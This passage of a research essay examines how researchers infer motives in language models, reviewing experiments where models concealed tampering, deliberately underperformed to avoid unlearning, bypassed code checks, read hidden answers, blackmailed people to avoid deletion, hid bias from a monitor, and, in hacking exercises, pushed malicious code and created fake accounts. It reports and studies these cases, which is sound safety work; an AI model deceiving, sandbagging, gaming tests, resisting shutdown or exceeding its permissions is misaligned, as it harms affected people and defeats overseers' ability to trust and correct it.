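| The review includes an assessment that the work is lawful | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
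| The company is in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced the warnings most, but more than half of the original warnings remained. A researcher who had stopped there might have concluded that the model had a general drive to tell the truth.

The country seemed to matter little until the researchers had removed other conditions. With the ethical and legal triggers gone, the model gave warnings in 18 per cent of runs. Moving the company to Sweden reduced this only to 13 per cent. Removing a cue that the company had misled its investors had no effect by itself (19 per cent). When the researchers made both changes, the figure fell to 3 per cent. Apparently either the original country or the cue was enough to sustain most of the remaining warnings, so an investigator who changed only one thing at a time would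 wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Singh and colleagues also kept the surveillance in place and varied the email's recipient. The model gave a warning in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 56 per cent when writing to a possible buyer, 29 per cent for a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. A model that simply wanted to expose abuses would have had more reason to tell the reporter or the regulator than the buyer. The researchers concluded that the model mainly warned people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information.

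The model's account of its motives depended on how the researchers asked, so any one question alone would have produced a confident but incomplete answer. When the model had to justify each edit, it cited investor protection and legal compliance almost every time, and ethics less often. When it had to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. When it had to choose between protecting the recipient and holding the company to account, it chose to protect the recipient in all 70 cases.

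A reader of *Why Did My Model Do That?* drew a conclusion Skinner might have liked, that the model's sensitivity to context is itself the finding, not noise hiding a stable disposition. On this view, researchers should ask which pattern of reasoning a situation brings out and how easily that pattern can be disturbed, instead of asking what the model wants.

This is good advice for describing Kimi's behaviour, but it doesn't account for differences between models. DeepSeek v3.2, another Chinese model, never warned the investors in the same scenario, so the difference must come from the models. A disposition that appears only under certain conditions is still a disposition. When a rat drinks after eating salt, for example, its behaviour depends on the rat as well as the salt.

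Comparing models also helped the researchers study deception. They gave DeepSeek R1 an easy maths test and a note in which a supposed earlier copy of the model explained that it had swapped the real questions for simple ones, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the figure fell to 7.4 per cent. For other models, it fell by at most half.

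R1 doubted the employee's note slightly more often than the copy's, in 16.6 per cent of runs against 12.2 per cent, but this difference is too small to explain the result. Its reasoning included remarks that it was the same model and should therefore act consistently. When the researchers repeatedly blocked such sentences and had the model write something else, its rate of deception fell to 33 per cent. They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with itself. But deception also fell sharply when they deleted the note's friendly closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this", so the tendency was far from a settled loyalty to other copies.

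### A disposition that passed the test

Changing the conditions doesn't always explain a motive away. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment on an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check to some code and then save its work. The code already contained many errors that the check would catch, so the model had to fix them before it could save anything. In 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check instead, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

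If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workarounds became steadily less common. They also considered whether the model had misunderstood the request and thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the task as an outsider, but it never did.

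*Model Incrimination* attributes to the model a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort. Skinner could have accepted this, since his pigeons also pecked more slowly when pecking was harder. He would have objected only if someone had then posited a state of laziness and claimed that naming it explained the relation between effort and behaviour.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that its users would disapprove of the workaround. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew this to choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It showed no such preference. They treated this result cautiously because the model might have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

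Most of the other cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* turned out to have a less troubling explanation than the first reports suggested. In 86 per cent of runs, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18 per cent, though the remaining blackmail still needs explaining.

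The collection contains ten cases, chosen to show that alarming behaviour can have innocent causes, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. Some of the innocent explanations are debatable. Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated on a programming task by writing known answers into its solution, and it stopped when it had to record after each turn whether it risked doing so. The researchers attributed the cheating to poor judgement. But a model that cheats only when it thinks nobody is checking might also have stopped, because having to keep such a record suggests that somebody is.

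The researchers described this work as trying to "incriminate" a model, which sounds like a prosecutor's job, though they were just as interested in clearing it. A later version of *Why Did My Model Do That?* uses the term "model forensics" instead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "motivation" to mean a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. This is close to an intervening variable, and much less than most readers will take the word to mean.

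### When a changed prompt misleads

Adding a sentence to a prompt may not change what the experimenter intended to change. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a document warning that a model scoring above 50 per cent would go through "unlearning", training that removes an ability, and would not be released. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it had treated the document as a request to score low, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation.

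The researchers tried the obvious remedy of adding a sentence saying that the evaluators wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the new sentence and decided that the document mattered more, although the remaining underperformance could easily have been attributed to a wish to avoid unlearning. When the researchers rewrote the document so that it kept the threat but no longer seemed to be addressed to the model, underperformance fell to 4.2 per cent. The same approach reduced it from 31.6 per cent to zero in o3.

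A change can also do more than the experimenter intended. In another of the team's scenarios, Kimi K2 Thinking had fifteen attempts to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, using hints that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. The program that gave the hints also revealed where the answer was stored, and the model read the answer in 76.8 per cent of runs. To test whether exam pressure was responsible, the researchers presented the task as a casual game. Cheating fell to 56.5 per cent, but the model now more often treated the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the answer. The effect of exam pressure was therefore probably larger than the 20-point drop.

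Good scenarios avoid some of these problems from the start. The instructions should have only one reasonable reading, and nothing in the scene should supply both a bad action and an excuse for it. R1's note from an earlier copy breaks the second rule because it contained both what to conceal and why. The scene should also be plausible. This is hard to combine with the other requirements because current models seldom misbehave in the ways researchers want to study unless the scene is somewhat contrived.

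Even a well-designed change to the prompt varies only the model's present situation. Skinner would also have counted the model's training among the conditions that control its behavior, and outside researchers can rarely vary training.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may behave differently from one that thinks the consequences are real. In Google DeepMind's original scenario, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs. That share was 89 per cent among the smaller number of non-compliant runs that followed an advance warning. Much of the resistance that remained after the warning may therefore have come from a model trying to solve a puzzle. The same suspicion weakens the team's best result, since a model that doesn't believe it will be wiped has no reason to resist.

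Suspecting a test doesn't always make models behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and took the action for that reason. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguish a model that only notices an artificial scene from one that works out what the test is for and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 remarked on a possible test in fewer than a tenth of the email runs, and it warned the investors about equally often with or without such a remark. This comparison is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only suspicions that the model wrote down.

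The most serious case so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In a July 2026 exercise, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

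Here too, the behaviour could have had an innocent explanation. In its first report on the incident, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and it could not say how far the model had believed everything was fictional. If that belief caused the behaviour, the model should attack only targets it believes are simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulated copies of the original exercise. The model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

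Tests supported the innocent explanation in the shutdown experiments, but it is less well supported here. A model that can say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people does not simply lack that information. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 has a drive to harm people or gain power, because it still had to retrieve a piece of data, and attacking the project was a way to get it. A version of the exercise in which the attack brought the model no closer to the data would help distinguish these explanations.

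It is also hard to say what the model believed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was going against its user's intentions, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. Mythos 5 gave one answer in its reasoning and another when questioned. Similarly, after reading the secret number, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases, but never called the same behaviour legitimate when the researchers had it view the behaviour as an outsider. If a model can represent an act as wrong without that representation affecting what it does, there may be no single answer to whether it "knew".

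Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. This is sensible given the replays, in which Mythos 5 gave invalid grounds for calling its targets simulated and often gave a different answer when the researchers asked it directly. A model's suspicion that a scene is simulated could still matter in some cases.

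Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of the test. Both explanations predict fewer attacks if the scenario is run again, so researchers would have to reduce the models' suspicion that they are being tested, change nothing else, and see whether the attacks came back. Rewording the prompt is an unreliable way to reduce suspicion, since a model may become more suspicious when someone insists that the situation is real.

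## Finding the inner state independently of the behaviour

Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over transcripts in which it blackmailed someone, subtracts the average over transcripts in which it didn't, and calls the difference "desperation". This direction will be active during blackmail because the researcher used blackmail to define it. The researcher has measured something real, but it would be circular to explain the blackmail by saying the model was desperate.

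Skinner's remedy for circularity was independent evidence of the inner state. Physiologists had such evidence for the AgRP neurons, which they identified without watching mice eat. Similarly, researchers can define a language model's inner state from material unrelated to the act they want to explain, and only then look for that state when the model acts. Researchers at Anthropic have done this for emotions, and others could apply the same method to goals.

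### Desperation in 1,200 stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. This gave them 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. They read a sample to check that the stories contained the intended emotions.

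The team then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be apparent, and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token (a word or piece of a word) onward. For each emotion e, they calculated:

v(e) = average activation over stories about e − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction, but leaves accidental differences between them. If the desperate stories had shorter sentences, for example, the "desperate" vector would partly represent short sentences. To reduce this problem, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. Their main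 findings also held without this step, and they concede that some accidental differences probably still affect the vectors.

Building the "desperate" vector did not involve Claude deciding whether to blackmail anyone or cheat on a test, so the vector won't necessarily be active when Claude does those things. But it isn't completely independent of that behaviour. Desperate people in fiction often do drastic things, so a vector built from their stories may partly represent someone who is about to do something drastic. That would make it less surprising that adding the vector leads to drastic acts. Vectors built from dialogues instead of stories gave similar results, but dialogues could share the problem. A better check would be to use only stories in which the desperate character behaves well.

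In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months and just received an eviction notice.

The most convincing check compared two prompts that differed by a single digit. In both, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one prompt and 8,000 in the other. At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion between the two prompts. In later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. The user sounds equally cheerful in both prompts, so the vector can't have been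 responding to frightened language. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, another study of emotion in language models, guards against mistaking a response to emotional language for an inner state by using only input texts without emotion words.

### What Claude says it would prefer

Before turning to misbehaviour, Sofroniew's team tested whether the vectors were related to Claude's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465.

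In separate prompts, the team asked Claude how it would feel about each activity, and measured the activation of emotion vectors while it processed the activity's description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Some of the 171 vectors would correlate with the scores by chance, but across 64 activities the largest chance correlation would usually be below 0.45. A more plausible objection is that fraud is an unpleasant subject, so almost any measure of pleasant and unpleasant language would correlate with the model's preferences.

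Steering partly answers this objection. The team divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector while Claude read the descriptions in one half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15 per cent of the time after losing 303.

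The team repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preference in the first experiment, the more it shifted preference when the team added it (r = 0.85). There would be no reason to expect this if the first correlations had only reflected the subject matter of the activities.

The experiment has two limits. The added vectors were large, half the average length of the activations in the same layer, so the model may have been in a state that it never enters without steering. The choices were also hypothetical, so steering might have made a description seem more pleasant without giving Claude any tendency to seek out the activity.

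### Blackmail and cheating

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter article about the same research, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of these scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

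The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then fell when the model went back to ordinary emails. This is suggestive, but the researchers had 171 vectors to watch. If each had a 5 per cent chance of rising at the crucial moment by coincidence, about eight or nine would rise.

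The steering results are therefore more important. These are the blackmail rates at a strength of 0.05, or a twentieth of the average length of the activations:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

"Desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects at the same strength, so not every disturbance of this size makes the model misbehave. The effects of other emotions were less straightforward. Moderate amounts of "anger" increased blackmail, but with larger amounts the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation.

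Negative emotions don't always make models behave worse. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotions increased that model's destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. This is the opposite of what one would predict by generalising from the blackmail results.

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made cheating more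 common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated while writing outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. In those cases, no one could have inferred desperation from the text alone, so the researchers' evidence for the state clearly did not come from the behaviour.

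The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused the company of heavily anthropomorphising its model. Anthropic replies that calling the model desperate points to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity with demonstrable, consequential behavioral effects". This answers the charge of circularity well, but not the charge of surplus meaning.

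### Whose desperation, and for how long

The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the text that the model is reading or about to write, no matter whose emotion it is. In the blackmail scenario, the same vector was active first for the executive's desperation and then for the assistant's. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions. They don't last the way hunger does, since people who skip breakfast are still hungry at eleven o'clock even if they have spent the morning reading about something else.

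Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with prompts to which Claude would probably respond in a different mood from the user's. In one, the user says AI systems make them nervous. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The later readings correlated strongly with the emotional tone of the reply (r = 0.87). Claude seems to have prepared a tone for its answer instead of carrying over the user's.

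The team found no evidence of an emotional state that stays continuously active for the assistant, but something else may serve the same purpose. A language model can draw on the activations it computed for earlier words, so a representation of desperation from one email could still influence its output many paragraphs later. The effect of AgRP neurons also outlasts their activity, so a gap in activity doesn't rule out a drive.

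Researchers could test for a lasting effect by adding the "desperate" vector only while the model reads an early email, then checking whether blackmail is more common much later in the run. Without such a result, the evidence supports a state that comes and goes with the text, which is very different from a drive to survive.

### Enough to produce the act, or needed for it

The steering results show that adding desperation is enough to make blackmail much more common in these scenarios, but not that desperation caused the blackmail that occurred in 22 per cent of unsteered runs. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline will make a person's heart race, but a racing heart can have other causes, such as climbing the stairs.

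Subtracting the vector is a better way to test whether the act depends on the state. Blackmail disappeared when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector, which suggests that desperation contributed to the unsteered blackmail. But this method subtracts a fixed amount however much desperation was present, and it may make the model unusually placid, which could prevent blackmail whatever its cause. A fairer test would remove only the component that is present, by ablation, or set it to the level found in similar runs that did not end in blackmail.

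Even a clean removal can mislead, because networks often have more than one route to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a very small system. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two inner units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Input | Intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | None | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 |
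| X = 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 |
| X = 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 |

In this example, units A and B can each produce the system's behaviour alone. A researcher who switches off only A sees no change and may conclude that A does nothing. Another who switches off only B finds that A still produces the behaviour and may conclude that A is the mechanism, though there is equally good evidence for B. Steering, by forcing each unit on when the input is 0, shows that both are connected to the output, which removing one unit at a time would miss.

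Large networks have backups of this kind. When researchers removed components that seemed important, other parts of the network compensated, which they call the hydra effect. Researchers usually don't know in advance which components back each other up, just as the investigators of Kimi's email didn't know which cues could stand in for each other.

To show that a model blackmailed someone *because* it was desperate, researchers would need to find that the state was present before the act in unsteered runs, that it was stronger in runs that ended in blackmail, and that removing it made blackmail rarer. They would also need to induce the state at a strength that occurs naturally. The Anthropic experiments provide some of this evidence. For instance, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the prompts that produced the most misbehaviour, though the correlation was imperfect.

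### Results from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because its methods can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

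In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't reliably better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

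A network with random weights still responds to the word "terrible" in a fairly consistent way, and a probe can learn that this response goes with bad reviews. Because the probe does the learning, its success is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

The paper recommends a simple test. If B is the number of randomised networks and k is the number on which the method scores at least as well as on the trained network, then:

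p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A small number of networks can therefore be enough for the test.

This comparison can also weaken a finding without overturning it. The researchers probed a small model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The initial numbers that the model assigns to each word accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing those numbers through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

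Researchers can also check the probe with a control task. They assign an arbitrary label to each word and train a second probe of the same kind to predict the labels. If it does almost as well as the first probe did on the real property, the first probe's accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

Sparse autoencoders need similar checks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models of several sizes and on randomised copies of those models. A separate language model described each feature, then tried to recognise the words that activated it from the description. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The descriptions worked hardly better than chance when the researchers replaced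 each word with fresh noise, so that no word had a consistent pattern.

However, features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a motive. A feature that responded only to the word "revenge" would be easy to describe, but it could occur in a network incapable of wanting anything.

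The emotion vectors pass some of these checks. Averaging would probably separate desperate stories from calm ones even in a random network, because the stories use different words, so that separation is weak evidence. The Tylenol experiment is stronger evidence, because a random network's activations might change with the digit, but there is no reason to expect that change to resemble fear. Steering is stronger still, because a random network produces no coherent behaviour to alter. A useful control for steering is to add random vectors of the same length as the "desperate" vector and measure how much they change the blackmail rate.

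### What Mythos 5 is supposed to have known

Developers now use evidence from inside a model to support claims about its state of mind. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It added that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Saying that the model is aware is a stronger claim than saying that a representation of wrongdoing is active inside it.

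Anthropic published more of its evidence after Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. These incidents were separate from the one at AISI. An outside partner had accidentally left the exercises connected to the internet. In the worst incident, Anthropic reports, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed, and later said it should not have.

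The model's behaviour is good evidence that its reasoning was biased. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. But it would be circular to infer from this bias that the model secretly knew the truth, and then use that knowledge to explain the bias.

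Anthropic therefore looked for signs of doubt in the activations. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written descriptions. The model referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not raise that possibility.

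These readings are independent of the upload, but they are weaker evidence than the emotion vectors. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can make things up. It might also add inferences of its own. In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, and the autoencoder described a real one. Perhaps the activations recorded only that a Stripe page had loaded, and the autoencoder added the word "real". Researchers could test this by running the autoencoder on an exercise that really was simulated. If it described fake pages as real just as often, the 19 per cent would not indicate hidden doubt.

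The evidence about motive is even weaker. Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the transcript. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent) that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the autoencoder repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may only restate the text. If so, the explanation is circular again, even though the evidence comes from inside the model.

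Anthropic tried to rule this out with an unreleased research model that had also attacked real systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The autoencoder showed signs of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but it means little if it rested on the other 15 of the 225 answers, because at a rate of ten in 210, a set of 15 would contain no such signs about half the time.

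Anthropic also refers to this model's "drive to complete its task". The evidence for the drive is that the model always went looking for simulated targets when researchers showed it unmistakable proof that its targets were real. Yet when researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its original target. A strong drive to finish should have made it more reluctant to stop. Neither of Anthropic's tools identified an inner state corresponding to the drive, so for now the term only summarises what the model did.

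Anthropic calls its internal evidence about Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. Both tools read activations without changing them, so they can't show whether hidden doubt affected the model's actions. Doubt the model expressed seems to have had little effect. When Anthropic reran the upload decision with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it uploaded the code about as often as before. So even a reliable reading of hidden doubt wouldn't show why the model carried on.

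## Deciding which goal the evidence supports

A model that edits its shutdown script may be trying to survive, to finish its task, or to follow whichever instruction it takes to be more important. Calling the edit "self-preservation" assumes the first of these goals, which goes beyond the evidence unless an experiment has ruled out the others. Investigators can turn Skinner's charge of surplus meaning into a test by listing the rival goals that would have led to the same results. They should then choose a name that claims no more than the evidence supports once those rivals are considered.

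### Different rewards, same choices

Some rivals lead to identical behaviour, and reinforcement learning provides an exact example. Suppose an agent moves from A to B, which pays nothing, and then from B to C, which pays 1. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a payment of 1 that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 now. Starting from A, the route is worth:

0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Now give the agent a "liking" for B. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that come from a potential, a number Φ attached to each place. If γ is the discount factor, moving from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the payment. With a potential of 5 at B and 0 everywhere else, the payments become:

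A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

B to C: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The agent now gets a large reward for reaching B and a penalty for leaving it. But the route from A is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9.

Other choices keep their ranking too. Suppose the agent can also wait at B for a step or leave for another place, D, which originally gives a reward of 0.5.

| Choice at B | Original value | Value with the "liking" |
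|---|---|---|
| Go to C | 1 | −4 |
| Wait one step, then go to C | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Go to D | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Every value has fallen by 5, so the gaps between them haven't changed. Along any route, the potentials cancel except for the one at the starting point, which is the same for every route from there. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is best, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this.

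An ordinary liking would be easier to detect. If the agent earned 4.5 on every arrival at B, lost nothing by leaving and could walk back to A, it would do best to go back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that don't come from a potential. The liking in the table can't be detected only because it doesn't affect what the agent does, so a developer could reasonably ignore it.

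A more worrying ambiguity concerns things the agent can't do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward for an impossible move can have any value without affecting behaviour. For example, if a model can't copy its own weights in a test environment, no amount of observation there will show whether it would want to. Observing behaviour in several environments narrows the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues add that researchers often don't need to find a unique reward, as long as all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A developer therefore needs to distinguish between possible goals only when they would make a deployed model act differently.

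We don't even have to use the word "liking". A reinforcement learner keeps estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that two learners make the same updates throughout training if one receives the extra rewards and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by the potential. An observer might say that the first agent likes B and that the second starts out expecting too much from it. Under many rules for choosing actions, the observer couldn't tell from the agents' behavior which was which.

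### Beliefs and goals come in pairs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe belief, desire and action as a triad: if we know two, we can often infer the third. With animals we usually have a good idea of the desire, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain so much of what they do. If a hungry dog walks past a covered dish, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model we see only the action, and have to infer the belief and the desire together.

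In one test of honesty, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. This same text would be deception if the model believed it was talking to the President and wanted to mislead him, but not if it believed it was writing fiction and wanted to give the user a good scene.

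Smith and colleagues looked for signs of what Gemini believed. After prompts from this test, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make the model give up that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were honest mistakes. This is plausible, but a model with the goal of keeping up a lie would also be hard to talk out of it.

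A model can also mislead someone without having a view of what that person thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. One test would be to tell the model that the monitor was off. If it had been hiding its bias, it would have less reason to be indirect and might start to mention nationality. If it had only acquired a habit, its summaries should stay the same.

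Even if we know a system's goal, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI whose goal is the best average outcome, and which has the exact success rates of two treatments in ordinary practice. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

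Two causal models of the disease fit all the ordinary results equally well, but they disagree about the new patients:

| What the AI believes | Treatment 1 succeeds | Treatment 0 succeeds | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 80% | 20% | Treatment 1 |
| Second causal model | 40% | 80% | Treatment 0 |

An observer with a complete record of the AI's past decisions and their results can't tell which model it has learned. The record implies that treatment 1's advantage among the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points, which doesn't rule out either choice. In other cases Bellot and colleagues can rule out some decisions, and this is easier when the new condition was already common in the observed data. Their proofs assume that the system chooses optimally according to its model of the world. Real language models fit this assumption less neatly, so predicting them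 from behaviour alone is unlikely to be any easier.

### Reading a belief to find a goal

If researchers could measure the belief separately, they would have two parts of the triad and could infer the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. They gave the model a text grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to move to the goal one step at a time.

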